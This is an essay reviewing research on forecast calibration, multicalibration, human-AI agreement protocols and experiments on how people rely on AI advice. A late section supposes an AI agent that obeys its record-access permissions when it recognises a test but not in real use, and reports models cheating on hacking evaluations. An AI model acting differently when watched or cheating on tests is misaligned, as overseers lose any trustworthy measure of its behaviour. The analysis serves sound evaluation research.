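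| 90% | 10% | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The third forecaster is the only one who isn't perfectly calibrated, but anyone planning a picnic should prefer them to the second.

Stricter checks don't entirely solve this. An inspector could check odd and even days separately, which would expose the forecaster who always forecasts 50% in the table. But if the weather alternates between two wet days and two dry ones, the same forecast passes both checks, although anyone who noticed the pattern could predict the weather perfectly. The inspector could add a check on days that follow two dry ones. However, for any list of such checks that a computer could carry out, even an infinite one, there is a randomised method that eventually passes them all.

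*The reproducible properties of correct forecasts* (Sandroni, 2003) extended this from calibration to tests in general. Suppose a test ends after a fixed number of days, and a forecaster who knows the true probabilities would pass it at least 95% of the time, whatever those probabilities are. Then a forecaster who knows nothing can also pass it at least 95% of the time, on any sequence of events. Keeping the test secret doesn't help, because the forecaster can prepare for a random mixture of possible tests. Shmaya proved that an ignorant forecaster can manipulate practically any test that compares forecasts with outcomes, even one with no time limit.

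These theorems are less of a problem for a hospital than they seem, because the ignorant forecaster learns each outcome before making the next forecast. A hospital can withhold the later scans until the program has made a forecast for every wrist. To be calibrated, the program would then need at least the fracture rate, though the rate alone would be enough.

The hospital can also use its knowledge that radiologists can tell broken wrists from healthy ones. Suppose 40% of wrists are fractured, and the hospital accepts only programs with a Brier score below 0.1. If every wrist had the same chance of being fractured, a forecaster who knew the true probability would give every wrist 40%, score 0.24 and fail. The test therefore breaks Sandroni's condition that a forecaster who knows the true probabilities must pass in every possible world. But the hospital knows that some wrists are more likely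 to be fractured than others, so it can reasonably fail a program that gives them all the same probability.

Foster and Vohra describe two other ways to make cheating harder. Some tests are easy to run, but an ignorant forecaster could pass them only by factoring large numbers, for which nobody knows a fast general method. Comparing forecasters is also easier than judging one alone. If one of two forecasters knows the true probabilities, a test can identify which one, though both may pass if neither knows them.

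### Calibration within every group on a list

Checking calibration on more subsets of the cases is also a way to address the reference class problem. Dawid (1985), in *Calibration-Based Empirical Probability*, proposed a criterion that requires calibration on a very large class of subsequences. Any two sets of forecasts that meet it must agree in the long run, and Dawid suggests treating the values they agree on as objective probabilities. But these are objective only relative to the information the forecasters use. A forecaster who sees only the girl's X-ray and one who also knows her age may give different probabilities, and both can be correct.

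No hospital could apply a standard that covers every possible way of dividing up the data. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (2025) points out that such a standard can't be verified with finite data and computation. In practice, somebody has to choose which groups to check.

Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, turned this into a method called multicalibration. They begin with a list of groups, which may overlap, and require the forecasts to be calibrated within each one. Let $S$ be a group on the list and $S_v$ the members of that group who receive the forecast $v$. Apart from an allowance for very small sets, the forecasts are multicalibrated if

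$$\left|\,v - \text{average of } p^*_i \text{ over } S_v\,\right| \le \alpha \quad \text{for every listed group } S \text{ and every forecast } v.$$

Here $p^*_i$ is the true probability for person $i$, given the information available, and $\alpha$ is the error the designer will tolerate.

Their concern was discrimination. Suppose 100 people from a poor district apply for loans. Thirty have steady jobs and a 90% chance of repaying, and the other 70 have a 10% chance. A program that gives all 100 the district's average of 34% is perfectly calibrated for the district, but a bank that lends only above 80% would refuse everyone. If the list of groups includes people from the district with steady jobs, the program has to raise its forecast for those 30.

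The algorithm searches for a listed group, and a forecast within it, where the forecast differs from the average outcome by more than $\alpha$. It then shifts those forecasts towards the correct value and repeats the search. Each shift reduces the average squared error, so the process must stop. For example, moving the forecasts for 5% of all patients by 10 percentage points to the correct average reduces the error by $0.05 \times 0.1^2 = 0.0005$. The error can't exceed 1, so there can be at most 2,000 corrections of that size. Since corrections only improve accuracy, a hospital can apply them to an existing program with little downside.

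The list of groups can be very long. A hospital that records 30 yes-or-no facts about each patient can define 438,480 groups using four facts at a time. In one bound from Hébert-Johnson and colleagues, the data needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups. Going from 1,000 groups to 438,480 would need less than twice as much data, as long as no group is too small. The computing time grows much faster, in proportion to the number of groups.

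Multicalibration removes much of the doctor's need to choose a reference class for the girl with the injured wrist. Suppose the program reports an 80% chance that its answer is right, and its reports are multicalibrated for children and for portable scanners. Among answers with that report, about 80% are right for children's wrists, and about 80% are right for wrists scanned on portable scanners. The doctor can use one figure that is correct on average for both groups.

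A group belongs on the list only if someone can identify its members before the outcome. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues imagine a forecaster who gives city A an 80% chance of rain on each of ten days and city B a 20% chance. It rains on eight days in A and two in B. The mayor of A complains that her city's sunny days were as sunny as B's but were given a much higher chance of rain. She is right, but nobody could have identified those days in advance.

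Multicalibration therefore leaves the program's designers to decide which groups matter, and they can include only groups defined by recorded information. Developers who never recorded skin tone couldn't have checked whether a skin-cancer program was calibrated for patients with dark skin. A hospital should publish its list of groups along with its results, so that patients and doctors can see which are missing.

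### When a doctor and a program compare forecasts

Some of the missing information may be available only to the doctor, who can press the girl's wrist and watch her reaction. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2024) presents a procedure for combining what the doctor and the program know. The program gives a forecast, the doctor replies with another, the program revises its own, and so on until the two forecasts are close enough.

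The procedure builds on Robert Aumann's 1976 theorem that two perfectly rational people who start with the same beliefs and know each other's current opinions can't continue to disagree. Collina and colleagues replace perfect rationality with a weaker condition called conversation calibration. It requires each party's forecasts to be right on average among cases where that party gave the same forecast and the other had just given the same reply.

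Suppose the program gives each of 100 patients a 40% chance of a fracture. The doctor examines them, raises the forecast to 70% for the 40 who flinch, and lowers it to 20% for the other 60. If the doctor's forecasts are calibrated, 28 of the first group and 12 of the second have fractures. The Brier score falls from 0.24 to 0.18. This improvement of 0.06 equals the average square of the doctor's changes, as it does whenever the party who changes the forecast meets the condition.

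It follows that they can't disagree for long. If they are still more than $\varepsilon$ apart on a fraction $\delta$ of cases, each further message reduces the average error by at least $\varepsilon^2\delta$. The error can't fall below zero, so over a long enough series of patients they reach agreement on all but a fraction $\delta$ of cases within

$$\frac{1}{\varepsilon^2\delta}$$

messages. To agree within 10 percentage points on 90% of patients, they need at most 1,000 messages each time. This is a worst case, but it isn't a very comforting one for a busy doctor. In another version, the doctor only names the best treatment instead of giving a probability. With the same figures, where $\varepsilon$ is now a difference in the value of the treatments, the limit falls to 100.

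Collina and colleagues show how to make almost any program meet the condition, but nobody can adjust a doctor this way. Agreement also doesn't show that either party knows much. If both know only that 40% of wrists are fractured, they will agree on 40% immediately. The theorem guarantees that disagreement between calibrated parties leads to better forecasts, so the theorem is more useful when each party knows more that the other doesn't.

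### Decisions without a settled answer

In all of these results, someone eventually learns what happened and everyone agrees on what counts as success. Benk and Sokol argue that researchers on trust in AI assume these conditions where they don't hold. In their example, software compares only two paths, and a hiker who follows its advice to take the shorter one is hurt in a storm. The hiker might have done better to wait for the fog to clear, turn back or phone someone with more experience.

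Benk and Sokol draw on decision theory's distinction between risk, where people know the possible outcomes and their probabilities, and ambiguity, where they don't know the probabilities but could in principle find them out. Both are small worlds, because people can list what might happen. According to Benk and Sokol, Leonard Savage, who developed the modern theory of maximising expected utility, thought it would be "ridiculous" to apply the theory to large worlds, where people can't list every outcome.

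They identify three assumptions behind trust calibration. The first is that somebody knows the right answer. A hiker can check on a map which path is shorter, but cannot look up which one will be safe. The second is that the standard for judging advice stays the same, whereas an AI system may change what its user wants. A patient who asked for a quick recovery might decide, after talking with a program, that regaining full strength matters more. The program's advice could then be bad by the patient's old standard but good by the new one. The third is that the options and goals are fixed before the advice arrives, though working out what they are is often the hardest part of the decision.

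Benk and Sokol treat following a program as only one way to handle uncertainty, alongside adopting rules, proceeding in small steps and relying on routine. They want AI systems to help people decide on their goals and how to choose, not just recommend an option.

The argument about goals adds a second choice to the reference class problem, because someone has to decide which results count as successes as well as which past cases to count. Suppose 100 hikers followed the software's recommendations, and it found the shorter path for 99 of them, but only 95 got home unhurt. Both figures are success rates for the same recommendations, but a hiker who needs the second and knows only the first can't calculate it from that.

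But the example also shows how people can make part of a large world smaller. Once someone records injuries as well as distances, hikers will have a better basis for deciding whether to follow the software in a storm, though they still won't have a complete list of what could go wrong.

### Specifying the decision

Benk and Sokol anticipate the reply that researchers only need a better formal theory. They think Guo and colleagues' ideal decision-maker works well only because someone has already defined the decision problem, including the value of each outcome. That is true, but the objection is weaker than it looks, because anyone who says that a person relied too much on a system needs some standard for how much reliance is appropriate.

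Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, set out what such a standard requires. An experiment needs a set of possible states of the world, a set of available actions, a rule that scores each action in each state, and an account of how the information participants see relates to the true state. Researchers may call a participant's decision flawed only if they gave the participant enough information to work out, in principle, the best decision.

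One of their examples is an imaginary experiment on booking flights, with these scores:

| | Flight on time | Flight delayed |
|---|---|---|
| Book | 0.5 | −1 |
| Don't book | −0.5 | 0.8 |

Under the scores in the table, a participant should book only if the chance of delay is below about 36%. Someone who never saw the scores might reasonably use 50% as the cut-off and book a flight with a 40% chance of delay. That is a mistake under the scores, but the participant was solving a different problem from the one the researchers had in mind.

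Hullman and colleagues examined 46 published studies of people making decisions with AI. Their framework applied to 39, all of which drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions. Only 10 gave participants enough information to identify the best decision, and three of those did so in only some of their conditions. Just seven used the same scoring rule to reward participants and to judge their decisions. Many reports that people rely on AI too much or too little may therefore partly reflect confusion about the task.

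Benk and Sokol welcome this finding but object that the remedy excludes the decisions they care about most. If studies must have a complete scoring rule before they can judge anyone's decisions, research on large worlds can only describe what people do. Hullman and colleagues largely accept this. They say researchers can still explore what people value in real decisions and test whether AI raises accuracy, without calling anyone's choice bad. Anyone who prefers a different standard should defend it as rigorously as others have defended expected utility.

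I think this defence succeeds, though it gives trust calibration a narrower scope than many researchers assume. It also addresses one of Benk and Sokol's main concerns, that people judge decisions by their outcomes. They admit that it sounds absurd to call the hiker's choice successful after a head injury, even if the choice was sensible. Hullman and colleagues also separate the choice from the outcome, since someone who takes an umbrella because of a good forecast of rain hasn't made a mistake if the day stays dry. Taking the short path may likewise have been a reasonable choice that turned out badly, depending on what the hiker knew about the storm and the lack of trees.

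The defence can't supply a scoring rule when people don't have one. The hiker can calibrate trust in the software's distances by checking them against a map. But the hiker's trust in the software as a guide through the storm has no correct level until someone has decided what the hiker is trying to achieve and what else the hiker could do.

### When the answer key is wrong

Even in a small world, the recorded answers can contain mistakes, as some of the experts' solutions did in the physics test by Chandra and colleagues. The team also found two questions that didn't fully specify the mathematical conventions, so more than one answer was correct.

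Such errors matter more as systems improve. Suppose the key for the X-ray program is wrong on 4 wrists in 100, and the program is right on 95 in 100, with its mistakes independent of the key's. The program will match the key on about 91.4% of wrists, so a doctor who trusts that figure will under-trust the program by nearly 4 percentage points. A perfect program would score only 96%, because the radiologists' mistakes would look like its own.

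The key can also make a program look more accurate than it is. If the program was trained on images that the same radiologists had labelled, it might have learned their mistakes. A program that repeated all four of the key's errors and was right about everything else would score 100%, although its true accuracy would be 96%.

People who mark tests naturally recheck the answers where a system and the key disagree, which is how Chandra and colleagues found the errors. Rechecking only those answers cannot reveal mistakes that the system and the key share. To find shared mistakes, a hospital would also have to recheck a sample of the wrists on which they agree, preferably with a more detailed scan or a radiologist who did not help make the key.

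## Whether people rely on systems more accurately when told how reliable they are

Guo and colleagues distinguished how often people follow a system from whether they follow it in the right cases. Telling people how reliable the system is could improve either. In most experiments, this information has changed how often people follow the system more easily than it has changed their ability to tell right advice from wrong.

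### Better estimates without better decisions

Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, asked people to use a model's help to guess whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. When people could see how confident the model was in each prediction, their trust matched its reliability more closely, but their final decisions were no more accurate. Zhang and colleagues suggested that people also need knowledge the model lacks to correct its mistakes.

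A calibrated model's answer to a yes-or-no question is always at least 50% likely to be right, so someone with no other information should follow it every time, however low the confidence. A doctor who can examine the patient has a reason to depart from a 55% forecast, but someone guessing a stranger's income usually doesn't.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. Most later experiments have tested language models, which explain their answers in fluent prose whether or not the answers are right.

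### What people think a language model knows

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues asked 301 people to judge how likely a model's answers were to be right. Each person rated 40 answers after reading the model's explanations. Some rated GPT-3.5 or PaLM 2, two older models, on multiple-choice questions, and others rated a version of GPT-4o on trivia. The researchers also recorded the probability the model assigned to each answer, but participants couldn't see these probabilities.

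On the multiple-choice questions, people generally thought the models were more accurate than they were. People were also poor at telling the models' right answers from wrong ones. Across random pairs of one right and one wrong answer, people's ratings were higher for the right one only 59% or 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The models' own probabilities were higher for the right one about 75% of the time on the multiple-choice questions and 78% on trivia.

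A second experiment varied the length of GPT-3.5's explanations. The long ones had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34, while the briefest replies gave only the answer and the model's level of confidence. People trusted answers more when the explanations were longer, but they didn't get better at telling right answers from wrong ones. They rated the right answer higher in 54% of pairs with long explanations and 57% of pairs with the briefest replies.

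The explanations also expressed different levels of confidence ("sure", "somewhat sure" or "not sure"), and these phrases strongly affected people's ratings. The researchers had assigned the phrases without regard to the model's real confidence, so to estimate the effect of honest wording, they kept only the ratings where the two happened to match. These ratings were closer to the truth and better distinguished correct answers from incorrect ones.

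In UC Irvine's (2025) announcement of the study, Steyvers said that developers can train models to give explanations of this kind. That may be right, but nobody in the experiment used a model whose wording consistently matched its confidence. People who did might learn to rely on its phrases more, or stop noticing them.

The people with multiple-choice questions also gave their own answers, and 82% of these agreed with the model's. People using GPT-3.5 were right 51% of the time, compared with 52% for the model alone. When people in either multiple-choice group disagreed with the model, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. Their answers were no more accurate when the wording matched the model's confidence. Like the people guessing incomes, they could recognise a doubtful answer but usually had no better one.

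With newer models, the average error in users' confidence can shrink or reverse even if users don't change. Someone who rates every answer 90% likely to be right badly overestimates a model that is right half the time, but underestimates one that is right 98% of the time, as GPT-6 Astra was on the physics calculations. That person would still be no better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones.

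### Disclaimers, highlights and hidden answers

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, tested three ways of making people more careful. In their study, 400 people each answered two logic questions from the US law-school entrance test and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars. They answered first alone, then again after seeing advice from GPT-4o. The researchers selected the advice so that about half was good and half was bad.

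One group received plain advice. Another saw the same advice with a fixed disclaimer that they should verify it. A third saw red or pink highlighting on words the model had given a low probability. The last group read the model's reasoning without its final answer and had to work out the answer themselves.

The table covers logic questions on which the person and the model at first disagreed. The average weights right and wrong advice equally. The gap is a simple measure of how well people told right advice from wrong, since someone who followed advice at random would have a gap of zero.

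| Version of the advice | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 56% | 61% | 10 points |
| Disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 57.5% | 27 points |
| Highlighted words | 52% | 38% | 45% | 14 points |
| Answer left out | 58% | 37% | 47.5% | 21 points |

Highlighting reduced average reliance by 16 points but widened the gap by only 4. The disclaimer hardly changed average reliance and widened the gap by 17 points, so the simplest warning seems to have worked best.

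Of the three interventions Bo and colleagues tested, only the disclaimer significantly improved appropriate reliance, which they measured by dividing the rate of following right advice by the rate of following wrong advice. The p-value was 0.04, and they made twelve such comparisons across the two tasks, some overlapping, so one result at this level could easily be luck. The disclaimer didn't significantly raise the ratio on the task with the jars, and none of the interventions significantly improved people's final accuracy on either task. Bo and colleagues also warn that people may learn to ignore a disclaimer that never changes.

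Leaving out the answer had a clearer effect on the jar estimates. If any move towards the advice counts as following it, people followed helpful advice 67% of the time instead of 91%, and unhelpful advice 57% of the time instead of 85%. The average rate of following advice fell by 26 points, while the gap between helpful and unhelpful advice grew only from 6 points to 10. Apparently, many people decided that finishing the calculation wasn't worth the trouble.

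Across all four groups, people answered 36.0% of the logic questions correctly on their own and 46.1% after seeing the model's advice. They would have reached 62.1% if they had picked the right answer whenever either they or the model had it, so they achieved about two-fifths of the possible gain. Their confidence rose more when they chose wrongly about whether to follow the advice than when they chose rightly, so asking people how sure they felt wouldn't have identified the mistakes.

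### Why a warning often changes only the average

A general warning applies equally to right and wrong answers, so it gives people no new way to tell them apart. Suppose the X-ray program is right on 80 wrists and wrong on 20. To one doctor, 60 of the right reports and 10 of the wrong ones look convincing, and the rest look doubtful. The doctor used to accept them all. After a warning that the program makes mistakes, the doctor accepts only the convincing ones:

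| What the doctor does | Right reports accepted | Wrong reports accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 80 | 20 |
| Becomes stricter after a general warning | 60 | 10 |
| Rejects reports on images marked as blurred | 75 | 5 |

The warning halves the number of wrong reports the doctor accepts, but the doctor also accepts 20 fewer right ones. It raises how convincing a report must be to be accepted, but doesn't change how convincing each report looks. The last row assumes that the hospital marks blurred images, and that 15 of the wrong reports but only 5 of the right ones come from these images. The mark helps because it gives the doctor information about the particular wrist.

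A general warning can still help people tell correct advice from incorrect advice if it leads them to check it. Bo and colleagues' disclaimer asked people to check the advice, but those who saw it spent about as long on the advice as those who didn't. Either the people who saw the disclaimer used the time better, or their apparent improvement was partly due to chance.

Highlighting particular words can also fail if it shows the wrong kind of uncertainty. A language model may give a word a low probability because several other words would fit equally well. A reader who takes the highlight as a sign of a factual error would doubt a correct answer.

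*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared displays that marked uncertainty in individual words, in the relations within an answer, or in the answer as a whole. Marking individual words made people agree with the AI more often but did not help them detect its errors. Similar highlights in Bo and colleagues' experiment made people follow advice on the logic questions less often. Neither experiment found that the marks clearly improved people's ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice.

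Cautious language has had better results. In *I'm Not Sure, But…* (2024), 404 people answered medical questions, some with help from a fictional AI search engine. When its answers included first-person expressions of doubt, people had less confidence in the system, agreed with it less often and answered more accurately. This shows that making people more cautious can improve their decisions. It doesn't prove that they became better at telling the system's right answers from its wrong ones, because people can also become more accurate by relying less on a system that is often wrong.

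### Drivers who used a tool for a week

Most of these experiments lasted less than an hour and offered small rewards. Bo and colleagues' participants, for instance, could earn a bonus of at most 26 cents. *Missing Pieces* (2024) followed 51 people who drove for companies such as Uber and DoorDash. On up to seven working days, they used a scheduling tool that estimated what they would earn at different hours. One group saw basic estimates, another saw more detailed ones, a third saw ranges, and a fourth saw ranges with a note that the estimates were uncertain.

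Each day, drivers answered three questions about their trust, scored from 1 to 5. The researchers counted them as relying on the tool if they planned to use it at least as much the next day and then completed the next day's survey. These figures come from statistical models that adjust for how the drivers' earnings turned out:

| Display | Daily trust, out of 5 | Reliance, from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
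| Basic estimates | 3.16 | 0.32 |
| More detailed estimates | 3.08 | 0.60 |
| Ranges | 3.52 | 0.50 |
| Ranges with a note about uncertainty | 2.77 | 0.59 |

The drivers who saw the note trusted the tool least but relied on it almost as much as any other group. Dropout may partly explain this. Only 33 of the 51 drivers completed all seven days, and the measure of reliance counts dropouts as having stopped relying on the tool. Drivers who lost trust in the basic version may have left, while those who lost trust in the other versions may have stayed and reported it.

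Drivers relied on the tool more on days when they thought they had earned at least as much as it predicted. The researchers call this perceived accuracy, but a driver who earned $300 after an estimate of $200 would count as finding the tool accurate. The drivers may simply have kept using a tool that seemed to bring them good days.

The study didn't record whether drivers followed good recommendations and ignored bad ones, so its reliance figures can't show whether drivers could tell the two apart. The interviews give only hints. One driver ignored the schedule during hours when he thought the tool underestimated his earnings, so his reliance was at least selective. Two others found the low end of the range hard to believe, though one of them had seen the note about uncertainty.

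### Telling people about a specific weakness

A warning about a particular weakness might be more useful than a general one. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* with 418 British adults who had no special medical training. Each person judged an AI system's predictions about 15 skin lesions. The screen showed a melanoma score, a score for how familiar the image was to the system, and a map of the areas that influenced the prediction.

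Five groups of people received different introductions before they began. The first saw no examples. The second saw examples in which the system was confident, the third saw examples in which it was unsure, and the fourth saw one of each. The fifth also saw one of each, and learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening an image could greatly change the prediction.

People who learned about this weakness trusted the predictions more than the group without examples, rating their trust at about 73 out of 100 rather than 67. They also estimated the system's accuracy at about 75% rather than 69%. But they had seen examples as well as the warning, and their ratings did not differ significantly from those of people who saw one example of each kind without the warning. The experiment therefore gives no good reason to think that the warning itself raised or lowered trust.

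Ventura and colleagues measured calibration as the distance between a person's average rating and the system's performance on the 15 cases. They found that describing the weakness affected calibration on some of their measures but not others. Even a consistent effect wouldn't have shown that people were better at telling correct predictions from incorrect ones, since someone who gave every prediction the same rating could still look perfectly calibrated.

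They also conclude that people's experience of the system mattered more than the introductions. Each person saw one of five sets of cases, and the set explained about 31% of the variation in how well calibrated people's case-by-case trust was, compared with about 3% for the introductions. But much of that 31% could arise without people noticing any difference between the sets. If the system was right on 9 of 15 cases (60%) in one set and 13 of 15 (87%) in another, a person who gave every prediction a trust rating of 70 would be 10 points off in the first set and about 17 off in the second. The set explained only about 6% of the variation in the trust ratings themselves.

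Calibration also showed no sign of improving over the 15 cases. This is unsurprising, because participants never learned which predictions were right.

### What people say and what they do

These experiments suggest that stated trust is often a poor guide to reliance. *Missing Pieces* tested the link directly, comparing drivers' trust with their reliance while taking into account how their earnings had turned out. A rise of two points on the five-point trust scale went with a rise of only about 0.06 in reliance, which was not statistically significant. Reliance was about 0.21 higher when drivers believed they had earned at least as much as the estimate. But the study was small, and its margin of error includes a rise of up to about 0.19 for those two points of trust, so it does not rule out a link.

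*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* also found that people reported relying more on the AI when the display marked uncertainty in the relations within an answer. They opened fewer links and made fewer web searches, but did not agree with the AI more often. As with Burgess's two components of trust, a questionnaire might therefore predict how much people check an AI's answers but miss how often they accept them.

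Questions about trust in general may mostly measure the person answering them. In the skin-lesion study, the set of cases explained only 0.2% of the variation in scores on a 30-question trust scale. People's background explained about 16%, and the only background factor that significantly predicted the score was how ready they were to trust AI before they saw the system. If a hospital used such a scale to compare two X-ray programs, the scores might depend more on the doctors who answered than on the programs.

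Questions about individual predictions came much closer to measuring an estimate of accuracy. Participants rated how much they trusted each prediction and how accurate they thought it was, and the two ratings had a correlation of 0.87, where 1 would be perfect. Lay people may take both questions to mean much the same thing. Participants may also have set neighbouring sliders to similar positions to save effort.

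In *Highlight All the Phrases*, Do, Ostrand and colleagues (2025) found that people preferred and trusted a display that coloured every phrase by how factual it was likely to be, and found its answers easier to check. These findings don't show whether people relied on the answers more accurately. To test that, researchers would have to include true and false answers and count which ones people accepted.

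Records of real conversations alone can't show how accurately people rely on a system. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) points out that these records show what users type next but reveal little about what users privately believe or later decide. A user may ask for a source but accept the answer regardless, or say nothing and check it elsewhere.

Trust questionnaires can still be useful when their scores are only weakly linked to reliance, because how people feel about a system can matter in itself. But researchers can't treat a higher trust score as evidence that a design improves reliance, or a lower one as evidence that a warning worked. To support either claim, they should record what people accept, what they check, and whether the advice was right.

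### Why calibration fails

If people struggle to tell reliable answers from unreliable ones because the information is poorly displayed, presenting it more clearly should help. The best evidence for this comes from Steyvers and colleagues, who matched the wording of models' explanations to the models' confidence. The models' probabilities contained useful information that their usual explanations didn't convey. A stronger test would assign some people to a model whose wording always matched its confidence and others to one that explained itself as usual. Participants would need some knowledge of the subject, so that they could find a better answer when they recognised a doubtful one.

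Too little feedback could produce the same failures. To test this, researchers could give two groups the same display but let only one group learn the right answers. If that group became better at spotting mistakes in later cases, lack of feedback would be a good explanation. The design of *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) suits this question. People see only the opening words of an assistant's answer, such as "I think it's", and decide whether to rely on it or look the answer up. With feedback, they can learn how often answers that begin with each phrase are right. Half the answers are wrong, and someone who always relies on the assistant scores zero.

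Feedback may also need to continue for much longer than most experiments last. A program that is right on 80% of wrists gets 12 out of 15 right on average, and one that is right on 90% gets 13.5. Luck often changes these counts by one or two, so a doctor could hardly tell the programs apart after 15 cases. *AI, Belief Calibration, and Human Decision-Making* (2025) is a registered plan for a trial with 8,000 taxi drivers in China, which would help with this problem. If those drivers vary about as much as the 51 gig drivers did, the trial's estimates would be roughly 12 times as precise.

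Teaching people how a system works may improve their reliance on it faster than feedback does. In *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education*, Haritz, Krone and Liebig (2026) argue that people need to understand when a system is likely to fail, because otherwise they fall back on prior attitudes and superficial cues. A ferry pilot who knows why fog blinds a sensor, for example, could predict that it will fail in smoke without seeing a long record of such failures. Haritz and colleagues propose a teaching method and argue for it, but they don't test its effect on reliance. Their case would be much stronger if an experiment showed that students who learned how a system works became better at spotting its mistakes on unfamiliar cases.

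Limited attention would explain why length and appearance have such large effects. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) describes research in which people tended to trust answers with references even when the references were invented or irrelevant. Trust usually fell once they checked the references and found them wrong, so they could use the evidence when they looked at it. If attention is the main problem, people should discriminate better when they have more time or larger rewards, even if the display stays the same. Bo and colleagues' results are mixed, since people spent much longer on advice that left out the answer but their discrimination did not clearly improve.

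Finally, researchers may have the wrong model of trust. When they try to calibrate it, they assume that information changes people's estimates of a system's reliability and that those estimates then guide their reliance. The drivers' trust was only weakly linked to their reliance, and better estimates did not improve decisions in the experiments by Steyvers and Zhang. Both findings count somewhat against the second assumption. But in those two experiments, following the model was usually the best choice even for someone who knew exactly how likely its answer was to be wrong.

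A fairer test would give people a good alternative. Suppose doctors are paid more for correct diagnoses and can follow either the X-ray program or a colleague who is right 70% of the time. If they say the program has only a 60% chance of being right about a particular wrist but follow it anyway, their estimates are not guiding their reliance, and correcting those estimates will do little good. If they switch to the colleague, the estimate view of trust predicts their choices well enough, and hospitals should concentrate on giving them better information about each case.

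## Whether an AI system's record under test predicts how it behaves in use

A hospital that wants to give doctors better estimates of a system's reliability has to base them on past cases, which for a new system are mostly tests. It then has to assume that real cases will resemble the tests. This assumption failed for the ferry pilot's sensor in fog, but an engineer could correct the estimate by testing the sensor in fog, which affects it whether or not anyone is running a test. A language model, however, responds to the text it receives, which may contain signs that the model is being tested.

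Suppose the hospital tests an AI agent, a language model that carries out tasks with software tools, to see whether it opens only the patient records it has permission to open. It does so in 990 of 1,000 tests. Suppose also that the agent treats all 1,000 cases as tests, but will treat only one real case in ten that way. Let $a$ be how often it keeps to its permissions when it treats a case as a test, and $b$ how often it does so otherwise. Then

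$$\text{rate in use} = 0.1a + 0.9b.$$

The tests show that $a$ is about 0.99, but they provide no information about $b$:

| $b$ | Rate under test | Rate in use |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 99% | 99% |
| 0.50 | 99% | 54.9% |
| 0 | 99% | 9.9% |

Another 10,000 tests of the same kind would measure $a$ more precisely but leave $b$ unknown. Tests that the agent does not recognise are much more informative. If it had not recognised 20 of the 1,000 tests, it must have kept to its permissions in at least 10 of those 20, because it failed only 10 tests in all.

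### Forecasts that anyone can score

An AI system's ability to recognise a test is less of a problem when nobody knows the answers yet. Metaculus (2026), a forecasting platform, runs tournaments in which AI systems predict outcomes such as how many cars Tesla will deliver in a quarter, so the answers can't be in their training data. Tests with stored answers are easier to cheat on, and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found cheating in all its evaluations of models' hacking ability.

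A forecaster's hit rate depends on how hard the questions are. As Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* points out, even a 100% hit rate is unimpressive if the questions are about whether the sun will rise. Metaculus therefore compares the ten best bots with ten professional forecasters on the same questions, and hides the professionals' forecasts so that the bots can't copy them. If the answer to a yes-or-no question turns out to be yes, the bots' score is

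$$100 \times \ln\frac{\text{bots' probability}}{\text{professionals' probability}}.$$

On a yes-or-no question, if the bots gave the actual outcome a 60% probability and the professionals gave it 75%, the bots would score about −22. The bots' average score was −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025 and rose to −1.25 in spring 2026. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports −0.26 for the summer, a gap that could easily be due to luck. A score of −20 means the bots gave the actual outcome a probability about 18% lower, in relative terms, than the professionals did, while −0.26 means about 0.3% lower.

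Only the best bots have caught up with the professionals. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 in the summer, and four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot. In another competition, the Metaculus Cup that ended in September 2026, AI systems took first, second and fifth place, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. The Forecasting Research Institute reported similar progress on a separate benchmark in July, in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

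Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that such questions are short-term and that AI forecasts tend to follow market prices, so they overreact to news when the market does. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, but its point about time is fair. The questions in the spring tournament all resolved within about five months, so the scores are poor evidence about forecasts for 2031. Builders could also update their bots during the season, so a company that bought one might not get the system that earned the score.

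There is also a little evidence from real use. *Hindustan Times* reports that FutureSearch, which built the system in fifth place, had gained 6% since June on \$100,000 of bets in a prediction market. One portfolio over one summer doesn't prove much, but this evidence doesn't rely on assuming that a test resembles real use.

### How sure models are of their own answers

The tournament scores are also indirect evidence about confidence, because the formula heavily penalises a forecaster who is sure and wrong. Suppose the bots give an event 99%, the professionals give it 80%, and it doesn't happen. The bots gave the actual outcome 1% and the professionals gave it 20%, so the bots score about −300. One such mistake in the 99 questions of the spring tournament would lower the bots' average by 3 points, which is more than the whole gap that season. The bot team therefore can't have made many such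 mistakes without large gains elsewhere.

That doesn't show that a single model's stated confidence is accurate. The team's forecast on a yes-or-no question is the median of its members' forecasts, which removes much of any one bot's overconfidence. In spring the top bot on its own scored −4.51 against the professionals. Builders advise one another on how to avoid overconfidence, though they disagree about whether to adjust a model's probabilities afterwards. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines*, whose author works with a company that builds such agents, still finds them sometimes too confident in their reasoning.

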